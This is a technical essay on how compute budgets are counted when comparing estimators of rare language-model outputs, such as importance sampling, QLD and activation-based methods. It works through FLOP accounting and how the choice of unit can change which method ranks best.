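# Counting compute when comparing estimators of rare neural network outputs

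## The estimators and the budget they were given

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine-learning model gives a particular output when that output is too rare to find by running the model on random inputs and counting. The problem comes from AI safety, because a model that fails on one input in a hundred million will pass any ordinary test but can still fail once it handles billions of requests or its inputs drift away from those of the test. Researchers have proposed several estimators and rank them by accuracy when each is given the same amount of computation. But the estimators use that computation for quite different things, so it isn't obvious what "the same amount" should mean.

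The usual test case comes from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which grew out of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit as the output, so the only randomness is in the input x, which they draw from a fixed distribution. They then pick a target token t and estimate Pr[M(x) = t], the probability that the model M outputs t on a random input. In Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), the example target is "tree", and the quantity to estimate is how often "tree" gets the highest logit on inputs drawn from the distribution.

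A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The input goes through the network layer by layer, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation. Multiplying the last activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, gives the logits. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse after a forward pass and computes gradients, which measure how much a chosen output, such as the logit of "tree", would change if a number earlier in the computation changed slightly. A model call is one input run through the model, with or without a backward pass. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. In Wu and Hilton's models, the last activation has 512 entries and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, so the unembedding alone takes 512 × 48,262 multiply-adds per input, or about 49 million FLOPs if a multiply-add counts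 as two.

### Five estimators

Naive Monte Carlo draws n inputs from the given distribution, runs the model on each, and reports the fraction on which the target was the model's top output. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true probability, but it is nearly useless for rare targets. If the target's probability is 10^-7 and n is 65,536, the chance of seeing the target at all is about 1 in 150, and if it never appears, the estimate is zero.

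Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the target more common, and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, a hit on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. A hit on an input that the new distribution makes a thousand times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth. The average of the weighted hits is again unbiased, provided that q gives some probability to every input that produces the target. Finding a good q is difficult, and Wu and Hilton tried two methods, both of which use gradients.

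Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input positions independent and changes only how likely each token is at each position. The new probability of token v at position i is proportional to p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T). Here s_i(v) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to having v at position i, roughly how much v raises that logit, and the temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. The average is taken over inputs from the new distribution, which depends on the scores, so ITGIS alternates between updating the scores and updating the distribution. ITGIS is weak when the logit depends on combinations of tokens. In a plain-language post on the paper, ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Changing the probabilities at each position separately does little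 to produce matching pairs.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) drops the requirement that tokens be independent and makes q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the target's logit on the whole input. The constant that makes these probabilities add up to one is unknown, so MHIS can't sample from q directly, and the constant must be estimated for the reweighting. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to favour replacement tokens that are expected to raise the target's logit, proposes one, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q over the long run. It discards the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point.

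Both samplers have to find inputs that produce the target, and they return zero if they find none. Sometimes no feasible search will find one, as in ARC's example of a model that computes the cryptographic hash function SHA-256. We can still estimate the probability of a given output by treating the hash as random. Activation extrapolation is meant to avoid the need for such inputs. It fits a distribution to the activations or logits of ordinary inputs and estimates the rare probability from the tail.

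The more elaborate version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which runs the model on n random inputs and keeps the last activation of each. It whitens these activations, changing coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal spread in every direction, and looks for the shortest vector that would make the model output the target. It then splits each activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent and combines every a with every b, which turns n activations into n² synthetic ones. Its estimate is the fraction of these on which the target has the highest logit.

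QLD can count the successes among the n² combinations without checking each one. For a fixed b, the target beats every other token when the length of a along the chosen direction satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The lengths that satisfy them all form an interval, so QLD can sort the n lengths once and quickly count those inside it. *Product-form estimators* (2021) shows that recombining N samples of K independent parts lowers the variance but ordinarily takes N^K evaluations, which QLD avoids by sorting. The gain is smaller than n² suggests because the combinations reuse the same n pieces, so the variance falls only in proportion to 1/n once n is large. QLD also assumes that a and b are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that QLD's estimates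 run too high, most of all for the rarest targets.

Gaussian Logit Difference, or GLD, is the simple baseline of this family. On each random input it records the target's logit minus the largest logit, a gap that is negative unless the target's logit is the largest. It then fits a Gaussian to the gaps and calculates how much of it lies at zero or above. If the gaps average −20 with a standard deviation of 4, zero is five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about 3 × 10^-7. With a standard deviation of 4.2, the estimate would be more than three times as large. The method relies on the tail of the logits being Gaussian, but Hilton says that a Gaussian fitted to the body of the distribution described the tail badly, and that this failure led to QLD.

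### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on three small transformer language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits, random English words, and fragments in capitals after the words "He screamed". In each distribution, the tokens at different positions are independent, which ITGIS requires by definition. For each model and distribution, they drew 256 targets at random from the tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, except that the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 targets on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer one.

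To measure the true probabilities, Parulekar and Liu ran naive sampling on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion), more than any estimator in the test was allowed. This gives the probabilities of the more common targets to within about half a percent, but those of the rarest targets are less certain. A target with probability 10^-9 should turn up about four times in 2^32 inputs, and they estimate a relative error of about 48% for such a reference value. They found that this noise was small compared with the estimators' own errors.

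Each estimator got a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this number to separate the methods. It is less than 10^5, so naive sampling has only about an even chance of hitting a target at the very top of the probability range, and much less chance further down. The square of the budget, 2^32, is more than 10^9, so QLD's recombinations can reach the bottom of the range. A single hit in 65,536 samples gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10^-5, which is above every true probability in the test, so naive sampling can only return zero or an overestimate.

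They scored the estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss, which measures how far an estimate is from the truth as a ratio, so that being wrong tenfold costs the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. With r for the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. It is lopsided: an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. (Anyone who looks up the formula in ARC's post will find the ratio the other way up, which would reverse this.) The average losses on the 4-layer model, over all eight distributions, were these:

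| Estimator | Average loss, 4-layer model (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best constant, standing in for naive Monte Carlo | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.48 |
| QLD | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.48 |

None of these errors is small. If an estimator were off by the same factor on every target, it would score 1.48 by being about 11 times too high or by being too low by a factor of 3.8. Of the two importance samplers, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and more sensitive to how tokens interact.

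The figure for QLD comes from code with a bug. Parulekar and Liu found that the routine looking for QLD's shortest vector rejected some points that satisfied the inequalities, and that with the bug fixed, QLD performs better than the published numbers. They also found that the choice of loss can change a ranking. QLD beats their own activation-space method, GA-AMLS, under Itakura–Saito loss because that loss penalizes overestimates lightly, but GA-AMLS beats QLD under a symmetric measure, squared error on a logarithmic scale.

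The other is the first row, because Wu and Hilton never ran naive sampling as one of the competing methods. A zero estimate has infinite loss, so they passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve that can turn a zero into a positive number. If nearly all of a method's estimates are zero, the curve in effect assigns the same constant to every target, and they used the best constant's score as the score for naive sampling. Under this loss, the best constant is the average of the true probabilities. Its score depends only on how widely those probabilities are scattered, so it would be the same with a budget of ten calls as with 65,536. For targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^-9 to 10^-5, the score is 2.38.

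That is slightly unfair to naive sampling. If the targets were evenly spaced, 65,536 samples would hit about one in sixteen, mostly the more common ones. A curve that gave the hit targets one value and the rest another would lower the expected loss from 2.38 to about 2.24. This reduction of 0.14 equals GLD's published lead over the constant. The calculation assumes an ideal fit and evenly spaced targets, so it doesn't prove that naive sampling would have tied with GLD, but the table is poor evidence that GLD beats it. QLD, ITGIS and MHIS are far enough ahead that they would still beat naive sampling.

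### Variance times cost

For estimators that average independent samples, there is an old rule for weighing accuracy against cost. Let V be the variance of one sample's contribution and c the cost of one sample. A budget B buys B/c samples, and the variance of their average is V divided by that number:

mean squared error = Vc/B

The equality holds because variance is an unbiased estimator's only source of error. When two unbiased estimators have the same budget, B cancels, so the one with the lower product Vc has the lower error at any budget. A method that uses three times as much compute per sample has to cut the variance more than threefold to have the lower error. Haugh (2017), in *Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods*, gets the same condition by fixing the width of a confidence interval and comparing the effort each method needs to reach it.

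An estimator's efficiency is one over the product of the variance of a single sample and the expected compute needed to produce it. Hammersley and Handscomb stated this principle in 1964, and Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, supported it with a limit theorem for large budgets. The compute per sample may be random, but *Unbiased estimators and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2015) requires both its expected value and the variance to be finite.

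The rule shows when the way compute is counted can affect a comparison. Take a target with probability 10^-7. Under naive sampling, V is about 10^-7. Now suppose an importance sampler hits the target once in a thousand draws and, in the ideal case, every hit gets the same weight. Its variance is about 10^-11, ten thousand times lower, so it is the better estimator even if each of its samples takes three times as much compute as a naive one. But if two importance samplers differ in variance by only a factor of two, the same threefold difference in compute per sample can change which one is better.

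The rule may not carry over to the benchmark, for two reasons. First, the rule uses squared error, while the benchmark uses Itakura–Saito loss. When relative errors are small, this loss is about half the squared relative error, but the losses in the table are much too large for that approximation to hold. Second, the theorem concerns large budgets, and 65,536 calls may not be large enough. Parulekar and Liu report that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues kept the budget at 65,536 calls when they moved MHIS to the larger model GPT-2, and the estimates were badly wrong, mostly too low. They suspect that the walk hardly ever reached inputs that produce the target. Such an estimator can still be unbiased, because rare, huge overestimates make up for the zeros, but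 unbiasedness is little help to someone who runs it only once.

The rule doesn't hold for a biased estimator. The mean squared error is then b² + Vc/B, where b is the bias, the amount by which the estimator is off on average. More computation shrinks only the second term, so the error levels off at b². Wu and Hilton found that QLD's performance plateaus in this way as the number of samples grows, as one would expect if the two parts of the activation aren't really independent, because more samples can't correct the error from assuming they are.

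Which estimator has the lower error then depends on the budget, as a made-up example shows. Errors here are relative to the true probability, so an estimator that is 100% too high on average has b² = 1. If that estimator has Vc = 1,000 and an unbiased one has Vc = 50,000, their errors with a budget of 32,768 calls are 1.03 and 1.53 respectively. Doubling the budget to 65,536 calls changes the errors to 1.02 and 0.76, so the unbiased estimator becomes the better one. Counting or omitting a certain kind of work can easily change an estimator's effective budget by a factor of two.

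### What "equal budget" leaves open

Wu and Hilton's phrase "roughly 2^16 model calls" sounds precise enough, but it leaves at least five things for someone to decide.

1. What is the unit? The paper counts model calls. ARC's post describes the same budget as forward passes, which is a different quantity once some of the calls include a backward pass. Cao and colleagues fix the number of calls and then report their improvement to MHIS as a 16.4% saving in running time on the 1-layer model.

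2. Do gradients count? ITGIS and MHIS run backward passes, which add computation but no model calls, while naive sampling, QLD and GLD get by without them.

3. Does work on the activations count? Once QLD has its n activations it still has to whiten them, search for its shortest vector, sort, and solve inequalities. All of that takes computation and none of it is a model call.

4. Who pays for what several targets share? QLD and GLD can collect activations once and use them for all 256 targets of a distribution, while ITGIS and MHIS search afresh for each. Giving every target its own 65,536 calls and giving the whole set one allowance are very different contests.

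5. When does the counting start? The temperatures in ITGIS and MHIS need tuning, and the fitted curve that rescues zero estimates needs targets whose true probabilities are already known, which in this benchmark took 2^32 forward passes for each model and distribution.

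## Choosing the unit: samples, operations or seconds

Researchers report the compute used for an estimate in samples (or model calls), FLOPs, or seconds. Each unit suits different questions, and a method can look efficient in one unit but inefficient in another.

A count of samples or model calls shows how much accuracy a method gets from each run of the model. The count is the same on any machine, and a reader can check it against the code. But a run on 21 tokens counts the same as a run on 34, and the count leaves out backward passes and any computation outside the model. This unit makes most sense when access to the model is scarce, such as when an auditor must pay another company for every query.

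FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a method needs. They put forward passes, backward passes and work on stored activations on one scale, so they are useful for judging which algorithm would need the least compute if each were implemented well. They don't include the time a processor spends fetching numbers from memory or waiting for earlier steps to finish.

Seconds include all of that. Someone with a particular machine and a particular program can use them to see which method will finish first. But better code or a larger batch can cut the seconds severalfold without any change to the algorithm, so a ranking in seconds partly depends on how each method was implemented.

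The better of two unbiased estimators is the one with the lower Vc, where V is the variance per sample and c is the compute per sample. Changing the unit of compute can therefore change which estimator is better only if it changes the ratio of their compute per sample. For ITGIS and GA-AMLS, switching from seconds to FLOPs changes this ratio by a factor of twenty.

### The FLOPs in a forward pass

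To convert model calls into FLOPs, we need the number of FLOPs per call, which we can work out by hand for a small transformer. The benchmark's 2-layer model has activations with 512 entries. In the standard transformer design, a layer of this size has 12 × 512² weights. Four 512 × 512 matrices make up the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two 512 × 2,048 matrices make up the part that processes each token separately. The two layers therefore have about 6.3 million weights. For each token, each weight is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two FLOPs, so the layers use about 12.6 million FLOPs per token.

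Wu and Hilton's inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, depending on the distribution, and average about 29. For 29 tokens, the layers use 3.65 × 10^8 FLOPs. Attention's comparisons between tokens add compute that grows with the square of the input length, but for inputs this short they add less than 1%.

The unembedding, which computes the logits, takes 4.9 × 10^7 FLOPs for one activation. The benchmark needs logits only at the last position, because the output is the token that follows the whole input. But language-model code often computes logits at every position, since training uses them all, and 29 unembeddings take 1.4 × 10^9 FLOPs, about four times as many as the layers. One forward pass of the same model on the same input can therefore take either 4.1 × 10^8 or 1.8 × 10^9 FLOPs.

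The same calculation for all three models, in millions of FLOPs for a 29-token input, gives:

| Model | Layers alone | With logits at the last position | With logits at every position | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-layer | 182 | 232 | 1,616 | 7.0 |
| 2-layer | 365 | 414 | 1,798 | 4.3 |
| 4-layer | 730 | 779 | 2,163 | 2.8 |

Where the program computes logits also affects how compute grows with model size. The 4-layer model takes 3.4 times as much compute as the 1-layer model if the program computes logits only at the last position, and 1.3 times as much if it computes them at every position. The effect is this large because the models are tiny relative to their vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unembedding accounts for about half a billion of the 8 billion weights, so computing logits at every position adds less than a tenth to the compute.

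At these rates, the benchmark's budget of 65,536 model calls comes to 2.7 × 10^13 FLOPs on the 2-layer model, or 1.2 × 10^14 if logits are computed at every position. Both figures are halved if a multiply-add counts as one operation instead of two.

The choice of unit matters when one method does a lot of work besides forward passes. If both methods run the same forward pass and do little else, the compute per pass cancels. We can express the other work in forward-equivalents, the number of forward passes that would use the same FLOPs, but on the 2-layer model this number varies fourfold depending on which kind of forward pass we divide by.

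### Seconds against FLOPs for four estimators

Parulekar and Liu measured both seconds and FLOPs for QLD, ITGIS, MHIS and their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS starts from 2,000 activations of ordinary inputs and moves them towards the target in stages. At each stage it discards the activations whose target logit is furthest below the largest logit, and replaces them with copies of the others. It then moves each activation by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold for that stage. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. GA-AMLS computes the logits after every step to check how close each activation is to producing the target, but it never runs the model's layers during this search.

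These are the median costs per target on the 2-layer model. The last column divides the FLOPs by the seconds.

| Estimator | Seconds | FLOPs | FLOPs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 3.34 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.30 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.91 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^11 |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | about 2.7 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^12 |

The FLOP counts for ITGIS cover only forward passes, those for MHIS include backward passes, and those for QLD and GA-AMLS leave out collecting the activations. The count for GA-AMLS varies little across the three models, from 2.7 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^15.

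The methods rank in the same order by seconds and by FLOPs, but the ratios between them are very different. GA-AMLS takes 5.7 times as long as ITGIS and uses 116 times as many FLOPs. ITGIS takes 54 times as long as QLD but uses only about seven times as many FLOPs. An unbiased estimator with the same running time and FLOP count as GA-AMLS would need a variance about six times lower than that of ITGIS to be more efficient in time, and more than a hundred times lower to be more efficient in FLOPs.

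GA-AMLS uses the same pool of 65,536 activations for every target, so once the pool exists, a further target needs no model calls. But the arithmetic for that target equals that of about 6.4 million forward passes that compute logits only at the last position, or 1.5 million that compute them at every position. With 6.4 million forward passes, naive sampling would hit a target of probability 10^-6 about six times.

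The hardware may partly explain why seconds and FLOPs give such different results. A graphics processor (GPU) is fastest on large matrix products, because it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. On small operations it spends much of its time getting started and moving data. A GA-AMLS step is almost entirely one large product, 2,000 activations times the unembedding matrix, which takes about 10^11 FLOPs. The published total corresponds to some 27,000 such steps, or about 30 stages.

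But small operations don't explain the slowness of ITGIS very well. Wu and Hilton ran ITGIS in 256 batches of 256 inputs. If Parulekar and Liu did the same, then by their count one batch takes about 9 × 10^10 FLOPs, nearly as much as a GA-AMLS step. Yet an ITGIS batch took 0.28 seconds, while a GA-AMLS step took 0.015 seconds. MHIS also fits this explanation poorly, because in the table it performs more FLOPs per second than ITGIS, even though Wu and Hilton's version uses batches of only 32.

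Uncounted work is a more likely cause. The published total for ITGIS is 3.5 × 10^8 FLOPs per sample, which is about what the two layers need without any logits. If the program computed logits at every position, each forward pass took five times as many FLOPs as were counted. If a backward pass takes as many FLOPs as one or two forward passes, the true total would then be 10 to 15 times the published one. GA-AMLS would use 8 to 11 times as many FLOPs as ITGIS, which is fairly close to the 5.7 times as many seconds it takes.

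Nearly all of the FLOPs in GA-AMLS's figure come from unembedding, while ITGIS's figure seems to include hardly any from that step. Parulekar and Liu don't explain the gap, so this explanation is inferred from their totals and could be wrong. Either way, the ratio of 116 is not safe to quote.

### A method without samples

Some methods make no model calls, so a budget in model calls can't limit them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes one. This Wu is Wilson Wu of ARC, not the Gabriel Wu who built the benchmark with Hilton. The method estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random, untrained weights over Gaussian inputs. MLPs are plain networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a simple function applied to each number.

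Cumulant propagation works out how the activations are distributed at each layer from their distribution at the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks means and variances. With more arithmetic, it can also track covariances and then third- and fourth-order statistics, which describe how the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

Because the method has no sample count, Wu and colleagues use FLOPs to compare it with sampling. They divide each mean squared error by the variance of a single forward pass, so that sampling with N inputs has a normalized error of exactly 1/N. They can then convert any error into an equivalent number of samples, and that number into FLOPs.

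Their theoretical result is also stated in operations. A forward pass through a network of width n takes on the order of n² operations, because it multiplies by n × n matrices. For a network of fixed depth and a small enough error, they prove that the best version of cumulant propagation needs about n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and holds only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't establish which method needs fewer operations at any particular width.

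In the experiments, the advantage depended heavily on depth. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order statistics. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post on the paper, reports that the best cases at 4 hidden layers matched sampling's mean squared error with less than 1/100 of the FLOPs. Using quasi-Monte Carlo as the baseline would narrow the gap somewhat, because it spreads its samples more evenly than random draws and did up to ten times better than plain sampling.

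Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events, by estimating how often a number in the final hidden layer exceeds a threshold. They gave cumulant propagation about as many FLOPs as sampling uses for 5,695 inputs. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695, while naive sampling with the same number of FLOPs does worse than always answering zero.

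The results are much less favourable when measured in seconds. On B200 GPUs, the method still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than in FLOPs, and ARC says that it often does worse than sampling. ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code, and most of the running time is spent on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which run slowly in pure Python. Wu and colleagues expect that more work on the code would bring the results in seconds much closer to those in FLOPs, which is plausible, but they haven't done that work.

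Wu and colleagues' FLOP counts are also partly hypothetical, because they count what a more efficient program would do. The statistics that the method tracks are symmetric: the covariance of neurons 3 and 7 is also the covariance of neurons 7 and 3. An efficient program would calculate it once, but the existing one calculates it twice, and the duplication gets worse for higher-order statistics. For wide networks, Wu and colleagues therefore count 3/4 of the FLOPs in the matrix products for covariances, 7/18 for third-order statistics and 5/32 for fourth-order ones. These discounts are too small to produce a hundredfold advantage by themselves, but anyone who wants the existing program's FLOP count has to undo them.

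The FLOP counter in PyTorch, the software they used, skips entrywise arithmetic, such as multiplying two tables of numbers entry by entry. Sampling does little of this and their own method, cumulant propagation, does a lot, so they also extended the counter to include it. This raises the measured compute of their method more than that of sampling.

The paper is not entirely clear about what share of cumulant propagation's FLOPs comes from matrix products. According to the main text, FLOPs are a suitable unit because almost all of them, in both methods, come from matrix products, which good code runs at full speed. According to an appendix, however, entrywise operations account for a large portion of cumulant propagation's FLOPs. The published formulas suggest that the appendix is closer to correct at the widths tested. The basic third-order version uses (7/3)n⁴ FLOPs per layer for the main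 matrix products and 252n³ for other work, which is 30% of the total at width 256. Entrywise operations usually run at far fewer FLOPs per second than matrix products, so even a well-written program might gain less in seconds than in FLOPs.

### Samples and rollouts on larger models

For models with billions of weights, researchers tend to quote savings in samples or rollouts, where a rollout is one complete generated answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the query fixed and estimate how often a model's answers to it are harmful. The randomness now comes from the model sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, and reweight all the answers by importance sampling. They report matching brute-force estimates with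 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 or 1,000 instead of 10,000.

The two kinds of sample require different amounts of compute. For a plain sample, the original model generates an answer and a second model, the judge, classifies it as harmful or not. For an importance sample, the altered model generates the answer and the judge classifies it, but the original model must also process the answer, because the weight depends on how likely the original model was to generate it.

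This extra pass takes about as many FLOPs as generating the answer, since every token goes through all the weights once in either case. It takes much less time, because a model has to generate an answer one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. So, without counting the judge, the 10- to 20-fold saving in samples becomes only a 5- to 10-fold saving in FLOPs, while the saving in seconds could stay fairly close to 10- to 20-fold.

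Angell and colleagues also use mixtures, in which they sample each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. This removes the need for a separate pass at the end, but the original model now has to run one token at a time, as the other model does.

Counting the judge brings the saving in FLOPs back up, because it adds the same compute to each sample under either method. For the harmful queries, the judge is a fine-tuned model with about 2 billion weights, and the smallest model tested has about 1 billion. If we count only the tokens of the answer, each token passes through 3 billion weights in a plain sample and 4 billion in an importance sample, so the saving in FLOPs is between 7.5 and 15 times. For a model with 8 billion weights, the totals are 10 and 18 billion, so the saving is between 5.6 and 11 times. In the tests for flattery and made-up facts, a much larger judge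 scores each answer twice, so the saving depends more on the judge. The sample counts also leave out the search for the best altered model, which used 10% of the queries in the harmful-query tests.

The figure of 10 to 20 is approximate because it compares sample sizes at which the estimates roughly agree, not sample sizes with equal error. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10^-4, the brute-force run of 10,000 samples should contain only about one, so its estimate is very noisy. For such queries, importance sampling with 500 samples may be more accurate, and the true reduction in samples may be larger than quoted.

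Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, reportedly needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It generates answers from several blends of the original model and a less safe variant, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. Each token of a blended answer needs the logits of both models, so 30 times fewer rollouts means at most 15 times fewer passes through a model, although it still means 30 times fewer judge calls. The figure is also based on a different measure of accuracy, which is how well a method separates requests that the original model accepts at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those that it never accepts. That measure gives little information about the error of each estimated probability. The 30 and the 10 to 20 therefore describe different kinds of saving, and we can't compare them to determine which method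 uses less compute.

Both figures also leave out the length of the answers. A refusal can take a sentence or two, while an answer that goes along with a harmful request may run for paragraphs. Plain sampling from a safe model yields mostly refusals, and the altered models, by design, yield fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that plain answers average 40 tokens and altered ones 200. Ten thousand plain samples then take 400,000 tokens. One thousand importance samples take 200,000 tokens to generate and another 200,000 for the original model to process, which is also 400,000 in total. A tenfold saving in samples would therefore save no FLOPs except on the judge, and the number of tokens the judge reads would fall only by half.

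## Charging for collecting and processing activations

QLD, GLD and GA-AMLS all begin by running the model on ordinary inputs and storing the last activation of each. After that they never run the model's layers again, so a count of model calls stops at the size of this activation pool, however much arithmetic follows. On the benchmark's 2-layer model, a further target takes GLD less arithmetic than one forward pass, while GA-AMLS needs as much as six million forward passes. (A forward pass here means one that computes logits only at the last position, which takes 4.1 × 10^8 FLOPs on that model.)

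### QLD step by step

Collecting the pool takes 65,536 forward passes. QLD uses the activation just before the unembedding, so the program can skip computing the logits. A 29-token input then takes 3.65 × 10^8 FLOPs, and the whole pool takes 2.4 × 10^13 FLOPs. The resulting table has 65,536 rows and 512 columns and takes up about 134 megabytes.

QLD then does whitening, and none of this computation depends on the target. Computing the covariance of every pair of columns takes 65,536 × 512² multiply-adds, or 3.4 × 10^10 FLOPs. Factoring the covariance matrix takes very little compute at this size. Using the result to convert every activation to whitened coordinates takes another 3.4 × 10^10 FLOPs, and converting the unembedding matrix to the same coordinates takes 2.5 × 10^10.

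QLD then picks the direction along which to split the activations. In his thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), Gabriel Wu explains that the two parts should be nearly independent, to keep the bias low, and should contribute about equally to producing the target, to keep the variance low. After trying several candidates, he and Hilton settled on the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target. Each target has its own shortest vector, so QLD has to repeat this step and all later steps for each target.

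The target is the output if its logit is larger than the 48,261 others, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. QLD searches for the shortest vector that satisfies them all. It uses a randomised routine of 200 repetitions, which projects a trial vector onto inequalities that it violates. Checking a vector against every inequality takes one unembedding, or 4.9 × 10^7 FLOPs. If each repetition includes one check, the search takes about 10^10 FLOPs, as much as 24 forward passes.

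The expensive step is finding the intervals. For a given remainder b, let z_i be the logit of token i at b, and let s_i be the rate at which that logit changes as the length α along the chosen direction grows. The target t beats token i when

z_t + α·s_t > z_i + α·s_i

which puts α above or below (z_i − z_t)/(s_t − s_i), depending on the sign of the denominator. The tightest of these bounds are the ends of the interval. The rates s_i are the same for every b, so they take only one unembedding. But the logits z_i are different for every b, and QLD has 65,536 of them, so this step amounts to unembedding the whole pool:

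65,536 × 2 × 512 × 48,262 ≈ 3.2 × 10^12 FLOPs

The subtractions, divisions and comparisons that turn logits into bounds add only about 10^10 operations. Sorting the 65,536 lengths takes about a million comparisons, and counting how many fall inside each interval takes about two million more.

| Step | FLOPs | Repeated for each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes for the pool | 2.4 × 10^13 | no |
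| Covariance | 3.4 × 10^10 | no |
| Whitening the activations | 3.4 × 10^10 | no |
| Converting the unembedding matrix | 2.5 × 10^10 | no |
| Searching for the shortest vector | about 10^10 | yes |
| Splitting each activation into two parts | 1.3 × 10^8 | yes |
| Finding the intervals | 3.2 × 10^12 | yes |
| Sorting and counting | about 3 × 10^6 | yes |

Parulekar and Liu measured 3.34 × 10^12 FLOPs per target for QLD, excluding the pool. The intervals account for 97% of that. The remaining 10^11 FLOPs are almost exactly the sum of the covariance, the whitening, the conversion of the unembedding matrix and the search, which suggests that their program repeats the whitening for every target. That would waste only about 3% of the total.

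For each target, QLD therefore uses the equivalent of 8,100 forward passes on top of the pool, or about 14% of the pool's FLOPs. Counting only model calls leaves this out. It is still far less than unembedding all 2^32 combinations one by one, which would take 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, the equivalent of half a billion forward passes.

### When the forward passes dominate

Wu and Hilton say that forward passes account for most of QLD's compute, and Wu repeats this in the thesis. They argue that sorting reduces the counting from n² operations to roughly n log n. That is correct, but it only describes how compute grows with n. Solving the inequalities for one remainder takes 49 million FLOPs here, and this number depends on the model's width and vocabulary size, so it doesn't appear in the growth rate.

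To see when the claim holds, we can divide the cost of the intervals for one target by the cost of the pool. For a model with L layers, width d, vocabulary size V and inputs of k tokens, the ratio is

V / (12·L·d·k)

The number of samples cancels out of the ratio, so a bigger pool doesn't help. With 29 tokens, the ratio is 27% for the 1-layer model, 14% for the 2-layer model and 7% for the 4-layer model. For a single target, the forward passes therefore dominate on all three, though not by much on the smallest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers have about 14 times as many weights as the unembedding, which makes the ratio about 0.25%.

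With several targets, QLD needs only one pool but has to find new intervals for each target. At the measured compute per target, the total work on activations exceeds the compute for the pool at the 4th target on the 1-layer model, the 8th on the 2-layer model and the 15th on the 4-layer model. On Llama-3.1-8B, this would take about 400 targets. The benchmark has up to 256 targets per distribution, so for the benchmark as a whole the claim is wrong on the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models.

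Wasteful forward passes can obscure how much compute QLD uses to process activations. If the program computes logits at every position while collecting the pool, the pool takes 1.2 × 10^14 FLOPs. On the 2-layer model, the forward passes then take more compute than QLD's processing for up to 35 targets. The processing takes the same compute as before but makes up a smaller share of the total.

QLD could also avoid most of the compute per target. A remainder is an activation with one component removed, and removing it lowers the logit of token i by the component's length times s_i. So QLD can get the logits of every remainder from the logits of the original activations, which don't depend on the target. A program could unembed the pool once, for 3.2 × 10^12 FLOPs, and keep the 3.2 billion logits in about 13 gigabytes of memory. Each target would then take around 2 × 10^10 FLOPs, including the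 search for the direction. That total is less than a hundredth of what Parulekar and Liu measured. Their count is close to what the published steps would take if followed literally, but it isn't a lower limit on what QLD needs.

### GLD and samples it can't use

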